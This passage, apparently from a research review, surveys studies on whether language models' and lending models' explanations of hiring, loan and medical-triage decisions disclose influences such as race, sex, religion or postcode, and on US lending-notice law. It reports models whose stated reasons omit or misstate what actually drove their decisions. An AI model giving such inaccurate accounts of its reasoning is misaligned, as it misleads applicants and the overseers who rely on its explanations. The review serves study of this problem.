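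Agarwal and colleagues caution that their applications lacked credit scores and other facts lenders normally have, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Their prompt format also did not match the models' training, and larger models might behave differently.

### Medicine

*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three more recent models by giving them the same description of headaches, blurred vision and nausea and changing only the patient's US postal code. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 75.1% of patients from poor areas to the emergency room, compared with 63.7% of those from rich areas, and the rate was higher for the poor area in all six pairs tested. None of 2,100 responses mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect of the postal code, so there was no such effect for their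 explanations to mention.

All three models did respond when the patient stated facts such as having no insurance. This may be sensible, since an uninsured patient might struggle to see a doctor any other way. But a doctor who reasoned this way could say so, and the patient could correct a wrong assumption. Wong tested only one set of symptoms and did not separate income from the racial make-up of each area.

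Other medical results are more favourable. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* varied the patient's race and sex in 286 cases given to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, and prompts that asked for reasoning first produced none. If race does not affect a diagnosis, an explanation that omits it is correct. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1's reasoning stayed broadly similar when only the patient's pronouns changed, although the risk factors it cited sometimes changed even when the diagnosis did not.

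A model's reasoning can also fail to reflect a change that should matter. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical exam questions by reversing a symptom's severity, negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. Across the eleven models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to 72.9% of these edits. One model, asked about chronic mountain sickness, reasoned about the acute kind. This is weak evidence of concealment, because two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed, and an explanation may rightly leave out a patient's age when it makes no difference to the answer.

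### Searching for unmentioned influences

The tests so far find only influences that a researcher thought to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might matter. The program then writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it, and compares the decisions. It reports a feature if, among the pairs whose two versions get different decisions, one version is favoured significantly more often and the explanations mention the feature in no more than 30% of pairs.

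The researchers ran this on seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points that the models did not mention. Every effect of race or sex favoured women or minorities, in line with Karvonen and Marks. The search also found influences that hand-made tests had missed. For example, two models approved more loans when the application was written formally.

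In the loan task, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one such case, the explanation for the refused version described the applicant's debts as insurmountable, while the explanation for the approved version said good credit outweighed the same debts, much as in the invented case of Claire and Peter.

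To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and either hide or state the preference. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly ignored all 40 stated ones. It can still miss any influence that the first model does not propose, and some of the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended feature.

Newer reasoning models do not consistently disclose more of what influences their decisions. In the loan task, QwQ-32B, which its developer trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned influences as a similar model without that training. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in the hiring test and Gemini 3.5 Flash's explanations in the triage test also left out such influences. Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

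However, an explanation can mention a demographic detail without disclosing its role in the decision. In loan decisions, Grok's texts sometimes called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the search counts that as a mention. If race did affect the decision, such a denial would mislead an applicant more than silence. An explanation can also discuss sex openly and get its role wrong. *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* describes a medical program that wrote mirrored justifications for a man and a woman with signs of a heart emergency. It gave the woman the lower probability, although her symptoms fitted the pattern the medical literature associates more with women.

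### The case for self-explanations

The best evidence in favour of these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Other language models acted as the observers. Each saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

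$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 30%, because 9 of the 30 percentage points of error were removed. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations from a different company's model that had given the same answer produced gains that were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. This suggests that a model's account of its own decision contains some information that an outsider cannot supply.

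When the task was to predict people's income from census records, explanations were no more likely to mislead every observer if the second case differed in race or sex, but they were more likely to do so if it differed in education or occupation. The failures seemed to come from difficulty describing a complicated judgement, not from a tendency to hide bias.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all the observers, depending on the model. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

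These findings are compatible with the omissions in the hiring tests. In the bank example, the name accounts for at most 100 split decisions in 1,000 pairs, so an observer who knew how the model weighed debts and income could predict most outcomes without knowing that sex mattered. The measure, like fidelity, scores an explanation by how well it predicts decisions, so an explanation can score well while leaving out a small unlawful influence. Mayne and colleagues also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

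### Training and editing the model

Developers can train a model to disclose what influenced its answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and ran each question with and without the hint. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would answer without the hint. This favours reasoning that mentions a hint when it changed the answer and does not attribute the answer to it when it had no effect. When the reasoning left out a hint that mattered, the first model rewrote it to mention the hint and then trained on the rewritten version.

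A monitor that read the reasoning improved by about 35 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines catching real influences with avoiding false alarms. It gained only 2 points on more general changes to a question, and the improvement did not carry over to hints against an answer. This gap is worrying for applicants because a sign of race or sex that counts against someone looks more like such a hint. Hase and Potts tested questions on general knowledge, logic, ethics and law, not decisions about applicants.

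Karvonen and Marks instead tried to remove the influence itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, $v$. They found the direction $u$ in which these lists differed most clearly between, say, Black and White people, and moved every list to the midpoint $b$ along it:

$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the list's position along that direction. The intervention cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test on four open models, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

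An explanation that omits race is closer to the truth after this edit, because race has less effect on the decision. The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The edit can also change who is accepted in ways unrelated to the gap. In the realistic hiring test, one model's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

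## Do people believe misleading explanations?

A false reason does little damage if readers recognize it as false. Most experiments ask people to play the judge, loan officer or recruiter who uses a model, and only a few ask them to play the person the model turns down. In both roles, people judge a model largely by the features listed in its explanation. They object when they read that the model used race or sex, and are reassured when they read that it used ordinary features.

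### Trust in a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, who all said they were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, and previous jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use. The researchers then built their bail model to use race and gender and to leave out previous jail terms and missed court dates.

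In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of the model, along with a fidelity figure. They then answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Named | Not named | 100% | 9.1% |
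| Explanation | Named | Named | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Not named | Not named | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Not named | Named | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Of the three explanations, students trusted the one that matched the model best the least, because only that one mentioned race and gender. Their written answers also showed that they mostly based their decision on whether those two features appeared.

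Judging by the percentages, each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is presumably one student out of eleven. Even so, the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. If naming race and gender made no difference, a split as uneven as one in ten against seven in ten would occur only about 2% of the time. The increase from 70% to 88% is a difference of only one or two people, so it is weak evidence that naming the expected features increases trust further.

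The researchers had warned every student that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A student who took this literally would have known that a model can use race even if race doesn't appear in the explanation. But since everyone got the warning, we can't tell from the study whether it had any effect. Trust might have been even higher without it.

It is understandable that some students said yes. The summary they saw matched the model 97% or 98% of the time and contained nothing objectionable, and they had no way to check it. They also had to answer yes or no, whereas a court could ask for more evidence before adopting a model. The experiment therefore shows that leaving out two features can reverse a first impression, but it doesn't show that a court would adopt the model.

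In a follow-up, the six remaining students could explore several explanations of the same model. For example, they could ask how it treated defendants of different races, and the program would show separate rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. If they had been as likely to trust it as the 70% group, a result that low would occur about 1% of the time, but six people are too few to estimate how much exploring helps. The method also depends on the company's cooperation, because a company could hide the influence of race by leaving out questions about it.

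### Noticing a bias and correcting it

A person who notices that a model is biased may still follow its advice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) measured separately whether people noticed bias and whether they followed the model. They had 350 people in the United States judge 20 applications for small loans, ten before a briefing about bias and ten after. For each application, participants saw a few details and a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay on time, then made their own prediction.

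The loans came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers assigned each applicant an invented gender so that men repaid on time more often than women. For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender and the application showed it. For the others, the model used the applicant's college instead, and some of the colleges were women's colleges. About 60% of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down.

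The charts were accurate because the researchers took them directly from the weights of a simple model. A participant who saw that an applicant's college had counted against her was therefore given a true but incomplete reason, like the one in the bank letter that cites a postcode but leaves out that the postcode stands in for race.

Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by gender parity, the approval rate for women divided by the approval rate for men. The model predicted repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men, so its own parity was about 0.67. The table shows the changes in parity and in participants' agreement, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair across genders. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

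| Change | Parity, model uses gender | Parity, model uses college | Rated fairness, model uses gender | Rated fairness, model uses college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Disclosing the bias, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Disclosing the bias and the link between college and gender, no explanations | – | +0.06 | – | −0.42* |
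| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* | −0.01 | −0.43* |
| Disclosing the bias and the link, with explanations | – | +0.16* | – | −0.66* |

When the chart had a bar for gender, the explanations exposed the bias, and the share of participants who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. When the bar was labeled "university" instead, participants noticed no more unfairness than people who saw no chart.

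Yet decisions became less equal in both cases. Participants who saw charts approved 13 percentage points fewer women when the model used gender and 7 points fewer when it used college. Their approval of men did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

Participants' comments fit this. Those who saw no chart relied on their own impressions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Some who saw the chart agreed with the model's output and wrote that applicants from women's colleges "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. A proxy can seem like a legitimate criterion when a participant sees a negative bar beside a college's name and supplies an innocent reason for it.

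Agreeing with the model made participants slightly more accurate, by about 4 points when it used gender and 2 when it used college, because the researchers built the data so that women repaid less often. Participants also made more equal decisions than the model would have alone, whether or not they saw explanations.

The briefing told participants that women's approval rate should be at least 80% of men's, but was only about 65% under the model. Some participants in the college group also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Among people who already had explanations, the briefing with the chart raised parity by 0.16 and their approval of women by 10 points. People without explanations rated the model as less fair after the same briefing, but their decisions did not reliably change, perhaps because they could not see which predictions the college had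 affected.

The gain of 0.16 mostly reversed the harm the explanations had done. Parity was only 0.03 higher among participants who had both the explanations and the full briefing than among those who had neither, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone also got some form of briefing between the two rounds, so part of the change may come from practice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Some participants were unmoved, including one who wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

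### Overruling the model

Participants in another experiment did act on their objections, but they did not get better at spotting the model's mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from the model. One group saw no explanation, and the other two saw highlights on the words that had mattered most to each recommendation.

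The researchers had trained two models that agreed on all 14 biographies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict a person's gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. Both models were wrong about six of the biographies, always in line with the stereotype. They classified three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

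Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 among those who saw job-related words highlighted. They also overruled its recommendations more often. Across the two groups, people who rated the model least fair overruled 52% of them, compared with 31% for those who rated it fairest.

This spread the errors more evenly between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, and job-related highlights widened it. Explanations that looked relevant thus led people to leave the stereotyped recommendations in place, even though every group saw the same recommendations.

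The explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants classified 59.5% of the biographies correctly without explanations, 58.0% with gendered highlights and 56.9% with job-related ones. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 57% right. Participants who saw gendered highlights became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. The gap between men and women narrowed partly because participants mistook more male professors for teachers.

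Whether this is fairer depends on what the person checking the model is supposed to achieve. It equalises the burden of error between men and women. But a woman whom the model has wrongly labelled needs someone to recognise the mistake in her case, and none of the explanations helped people do that.

The two experiments seem to conflict on explanations that reveal the use of gender, which made decisions less equal in the loan study and errors more equal in the biography study. The studies used different measures and also displayed the explanations differently. The loan study showed gender as one bar among several, so a participant could disapprove of its use and still find enough negative bars to reject the applicant. In the biography study, the highlighted words were nearly all about gender and gave participants no other reason to agree. If the difference in displays explains the results,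 an explanation that mixes one unlawful reason with four ordinary ones may do little to protect the applicant, even though it discloses all of them.

Explanations can also persuade people regardless of their quality. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Participants were an estimated 4.9 times more likely to switch to the AI's suggestion if it came with a bar chart of the features that mattered, and 6.5 times more likely if it came with the same content in words. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an earlier finding that explanations with no information about the model can earn about as much trust as real ones.

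People may follow a biased model even without an explanation. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants who chose among job candidates with an AI's help adopted its racial preferences unless the bias was obvious. Even when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's recommendations. Lead author Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review.

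Participants in the studies so far had no reason to want a particular answer, but a loan officer with a bonus at stake may prefer not to know why the model refused someone a loan. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to overrule its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable.

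When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, however, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan found that this avoidance faded if participants were promised purely financial explanations, or if the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. This suggests that they were avoiding an unwelcome discovery rather than trying to read less. Their preference also gives companies that sell such models a reason to offer explanations that never mention race or sex.

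### What applicants believe

Far less is known about whether the people affected by a decision believe a misleading explanation of it. Recent studies measure which procedures applicants prefer or how fair they find a process. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) does this for job applicants, comparing AI and human decisions. Nobody seems to have given applicants a false reason after a real refusal and then tracked whether they believed it, appealed or changed their behavior. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people imagined being refused.

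In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had denied them a loan. The participants came from the research firm Kantar's consumer panel, and each group of 100 matched the population by age and gender.

Half the participants took the place of a real woman from a German credit dataset. The model had refused her but would have accepted her if she were a man. They knew that the model used sex as an input. They then got either no explanation or one of three kinds: a points table that openly gave women fewer points, Shapley values for each feature, or counterfactuals.

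| Explanation of the sexist refusal | Made a critical comment | Wished to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 58% |
| Points table | 51% | 55% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 37% |

The counterfactuals covered only the size and length of the loan, because an applicant can change those. They were true but did not indicate that a man would have got the loan. Participants who read them criticised the decision less often than people who got no explanation (p = 0.016). They also seemed less inclined to contest it, but that difference is less certain (p = 0.1). They commented about as often (38%) as people who got counterfactuals from a model that did not use sex (39%).

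Participants rated the decision about as fair with counterfactuals (3.45 on average) as with no explanation (3.48). The counterfactuals may have given them something to do other than complain. John-Mathews argues that a company that tests several explanations on its customers will therefore settle on the kind least likely to expose discrimination. Lipton warned about this process, in which developers tune explanations to satisfy their audience. The evidence is modest because the participants had lost nothing and many were men imagining themselves in a woman's position.

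People do react when a reason openly admits discrimination. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked about 200 participants to judge a hiring decision. They rated it much more unfair when the stated reason was discriminatory than when it was the applicant's experience or when no reason was given. The type of reason accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings. But, as the paper acknowledges, no employer would send a discriminatory reason, since it would amount to a confession.

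A refused borrower also normally sees only one style of explanation, so she has nothing to compare her letter with. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on people's judgments of how just automated decisions were. The style of explanation mattered mainly to participants who saw several styles. For those who saw one style repeatedly, differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanation.

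A reason can also mislead her about the world outside the bank. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals, including one that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

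Participants who read the counterfactuals were more willing than those who saw only the prediction to recommend the changes the counterfactuals mentioned, including implausible ones. But they did not consider the features more predictive of salary. The effect on recommendations was fairly small in the first experiment, with 93 participants, but appeared again in a second with 271.

In the second experiment, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what caused higher salaries. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level of participants who had seen no counterfactuals. A warning can therefore help, at least when it appears beside every question and concerns a claim that people can check against common sense. An applicant who is told in a letter that her debts were too high is less able to check that claim.

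Companies sometimes reassure applicants instead of giving them a reason. Northeastern University describes an experiment in which job candidates viewed AI screening more favourably after being told that the algorithm was "blind" to race, gender and age. A model can fit that description and still use proxies for all three. Applicants may be warier after an actual decision. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler surveyed nearly 250 people after an online exercise in which they were accepted or rejected for a role they wanted. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* reports that claims that the AI was unbiased did not convince them and could make them resentful.

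People who distrust a general assurance may still believe a specific reason. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed recent applicants, who asked for personal accounts of why they had failed and how they could improve. Four in ten said they would not apply to the same employer again without an explanation. An employer can meet this demand with any reason that sounds personal, even if it is false.

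Applicants also value the chance to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between hiring systems that differed in their error rates and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit. The value participants placed on appeals, opt-outs and audits did not follow the pattern expected if they wanted them only to correct errors, so they seem to have valued these options partly for their own sake. But participants only chose between systems and did not file appeals, and the experiment did not test whether a misleading reason would discourage people from appealing.

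There is some reason to think that a misleading explanation would discourage people from contesting a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that advice on how to get accepted next time assumes the refusal was correct, whereas an applicant who contests it believes she would have repaid the loan. The paper argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value to her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that if an employee made the final decision with a model's help, the applicant would also need to know how that employee used the model's recommendation. Neither paper measures how often refused applicants drop a complaint they could have won after reading that their income was too low.

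## What must a rejected applicant be told, and must it be true?

US law requires a lender to give its actual reasons for refusing credit, and EU law requires a company to explain how it actually used a person's data. A lender that invents a reason breaks either rule. But both rules leave the lender considerable choice among true reasons, and the applicant can't easily check the one she gets.

### What US lenders must disclose

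The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses a completed application normally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

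Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that under the regulation, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason and "must disclose the actual reasons for denial". A lender that gives an applicant's income as the reason when the model would have refused her at any income does not meet this standard.

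Lenders do not have to give much detail, however. They usually give no more than four reasons, often in stock phrases from a sample form, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". They need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

Using AI does not exempt a lender from this duty. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) told members of Congress in August 2026 that the duty already covers refusals made with AI. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged regulators that month to reject the claim that a model's complexity excuses a lender from giving specific, accurate reasons.

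Rejected job applicants have much weaker rights. US law generally doesn't require an employer to explain a rejection, though the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles people turned down because of a credit report to some information.

### How a score becomes a reason

Neither ECOA nor Regulation B defines a principal reason precisely. The regulation's official interpretation, first published in 1985, suggests that a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who barely passed or all applicants. The reasons are then the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

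The two methods can produce entirely different letters. Suppose a lender requires 70 points and an applicant scores 50.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Length of employment | 5 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 18 | 22 | 3 | 7 |
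| Credit history | 10 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, the first method gives length of employment and credit history, and the second gives income and debt. The lists share no factors, yet the official interpretation supports both. Neither list shows her how to get the loan, because if she raised its two factors to the average, she would have 65 points with the first list and 69 with the second, and the lender would refuse her again.

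A lender with a more complicated model can do something similar by using SHAP to calculate each feature's share, then translating the features that lowered the score most into stock phrases. For a model that only adds up points, the independent version of SHAP reproduces the last column of the table exactly, with minus signs. If the lender compares her only with people who barely passed, it reproduces the second-to-last column. For such models, using SHAP continues the old practice, and the choice of comparison group is still arbitrary.

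The similarity ends when one feature's effect depends on another. SHAP can then assign influence to a feature that had none, as it did when it attributed the existing customer's low limit to renting. Translating the result into stock phrases can add a second error, because quite different features may share one phrase.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed both problems in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, which told lenders not to use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The bureau's director at the time, Rohit Chopra, said that an applicant's right to a specific explanation "is not diminished" when a company uses an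 algorithm it doesn't understand, according to Visbanking's *CFPB*.

Under Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, a lender may not pick the closest item on the sample form if it does not accurately describe the reason for the decision. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should give details such as the type of business.

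Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without the procedure required to change a regulation. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give actual reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it does not depend on any circular. Without the 2022 circular, lenders would lose the explicit warning that running SHAP or LIME does not by itself establish the actual reasons.

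### The power to choose what to disclose

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that rules of this kind give lenders a power that lawmakers did not foresee. A notice is supposed to return some control to the applicant, but any notice short enough to be useful must leave out most of the model. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the lender therefore decides what the applicant learns, and can choose in its own interest.

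The choice is hard to avoid because income and years of employment have no common unit. Software usually creates one from the spread of values in the lender's data. One lender might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another might use $10,000, so the two could send the same applicant different explanations. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for the applicant to get a raise or stay in the job another year.

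Following the advice can also change a factor the letter left out. An applicant who is told to earn more may take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also uses length of employment, she may be refused again despite following the advice. Waiting for a raise would have improved both her income and her length of employment, but the lender rarely knows which of these options she has.

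Some models also give a higher score for a feature only when it falls within a certain range. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a model scores people who have spent two to four years in their job higher than those who have stayed five or more. A long-serving applicant whose notice cited "length of employment" would probably guess wrong about what it meant.

Interest rates give the lender a more obvious opportunity. A counterfactual explanation describes how to reach a particular outcome, and "approved" may mean approved at a high rate. The lender could tell an applicant what she needs for an expensive loan without mentioning what would get her a cheap one, and she might not realise that a cheaper loan was available.

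Barocas and colleagues distinguish two purposes of an explanation. One is to give the applicant the principal reason for her rejection, the factor that counted most heavily against her, which she may deserve to know even if she can't change it. The other is to give her a counterfactual, which shows her how to succeed next time. A lender that gave only counterfactuals to comply with a law against discrimination could lead her to believe that she had controlled the outcome when it depended largely on race.

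The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A lender could tailor its advice to the applicant's health, family and plans, but it would have to intrude on her privacy to learn about them. People give lawyers such information, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interests. A lender could instead offer many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes. With enough counterfactuals, applicants could work out how the model makes decisions, so a lender that wanted to keep the model secret would object.

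Barocas and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not document a lender abusing this power. Their argument fits Bordt and colleagues' point that the lender and the applicant may have opposed interests. Regulation B limits the power, since a lender may not omit a principal reason merely because it is embarrassing. But that limit depends on how "principal" is defined, and the invented applicant above could lawfully have received either of two letters.

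### The retreat from disparate-impact rules

A notice can be accurate without revealing that a factor such as postcode or school works against one racial group. US regulators have traditionally looked for this using disparate impact analysis. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally, and the lender either cannot justify it or could have met the same business need with less harm. Detecting this requires the records of many applicants. Better Markets argues that this analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination by models that rely on seemingly neutral proxies.

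Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact enforcement, which an executive order made a low priority in April 2025. In February 2026, Elizabeth Warren and other Senate Democrats wrote to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration, which had removed references to disparate impact from their supervision of banks and credit unions. The senators complained that this made discrimination much harder for examiners to uncover (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

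The CFPB went further in November 2025 and proposed amending Regulation B to state that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. It argued mainly that the act lacks the language about effects found in some other discrimination laws. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) replied that Congress had rejected a draft that banned only "invidious" discrimination and chosen the broader word "discriminate". It added that the agencies enforcing ECOA had long read the act to include disparate impact, and that ten of them had said so in a 1994 joint statement.

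None of this permits a lender to give a false reason, because the proposal concerned liability for discriminatory effects, not the duty to send accurate notices. But the proposal would weaken the check that can reveal when a reason is true but incomplete.

### What bank regulators said in November 2026

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of what the agency calls "super intelligence". It sets no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat the technology as a separate category of risk, and should examine more important uses more closely. A bank may classify its uses by their potential consequences and the degree of human oversight instead of by the technology's sophistication.

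NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported Better Markets' objection that the OCC's AI framework for banks ignores the risk to fair lending when an algorithm refuses credit without clear reasons. The OCC could answer that the framework supplements existing compliance practices, so an examiner can still check adverse action notices under Regulation B. This is a fair answer to the concern about false reasons, but a weaker one to the concern about proxies, because the OCC had already removed disparate impact from its examinations.

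Better Markets had raised a related concern in August about SR 26-2, federal guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Better Markets complained that this left banks on their own to govern the systems they understand least. These include language models, whose stated reasons are especially hard to check.

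The Federal Reserve warned more directly that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that a borrower's rights depend on where the lender got such a record. If it came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, so the borrower knows where to dispute an error.

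There is also a case for using such records. *Alternative Data* (2026), an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes adults who would repay a loan but have little or no credit history. Information on the money moving through their bank accounts could help them get credit. The article considers such financial data more promising for responsible lending than non-financial data, such as a person's education.

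### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The case involved both a school-based variable and inaccurate notices.

The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest's refinancing model had used the cohort default rate of the applicant's school, which is the share of its former students who default on their loans. This rate does not measure the applicant's own repayment record. According to the office, using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The office also alleged that, until 2023, Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

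The office separately alleged that Earnest sent rejected applicants notices with inaccurate reasons, so that they did not learn the real grounds for the decision.

Earnest agreed to pay the money, test its models for unfair lending, set up internal controls and risk assessments, and report to the attorney general on its compliance. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. The case is therefore evidence of what a state regulator will pursue, but it does not prove that Earnest misled its applicants.

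The two main allegations called for different remedies. With accurate notices, some applicants would have learned that their school had counted against them, but only an analysis of many decisions could show how the variable affected Black and Hispanic applicants as a group. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, people who saw that an applicant's college had lowered her score often considered the college a legitimate criterion. The case also shows that states can pursue disparate impact claims under their own laws while federal agencies pull back from such claims.

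### Colorado's new law

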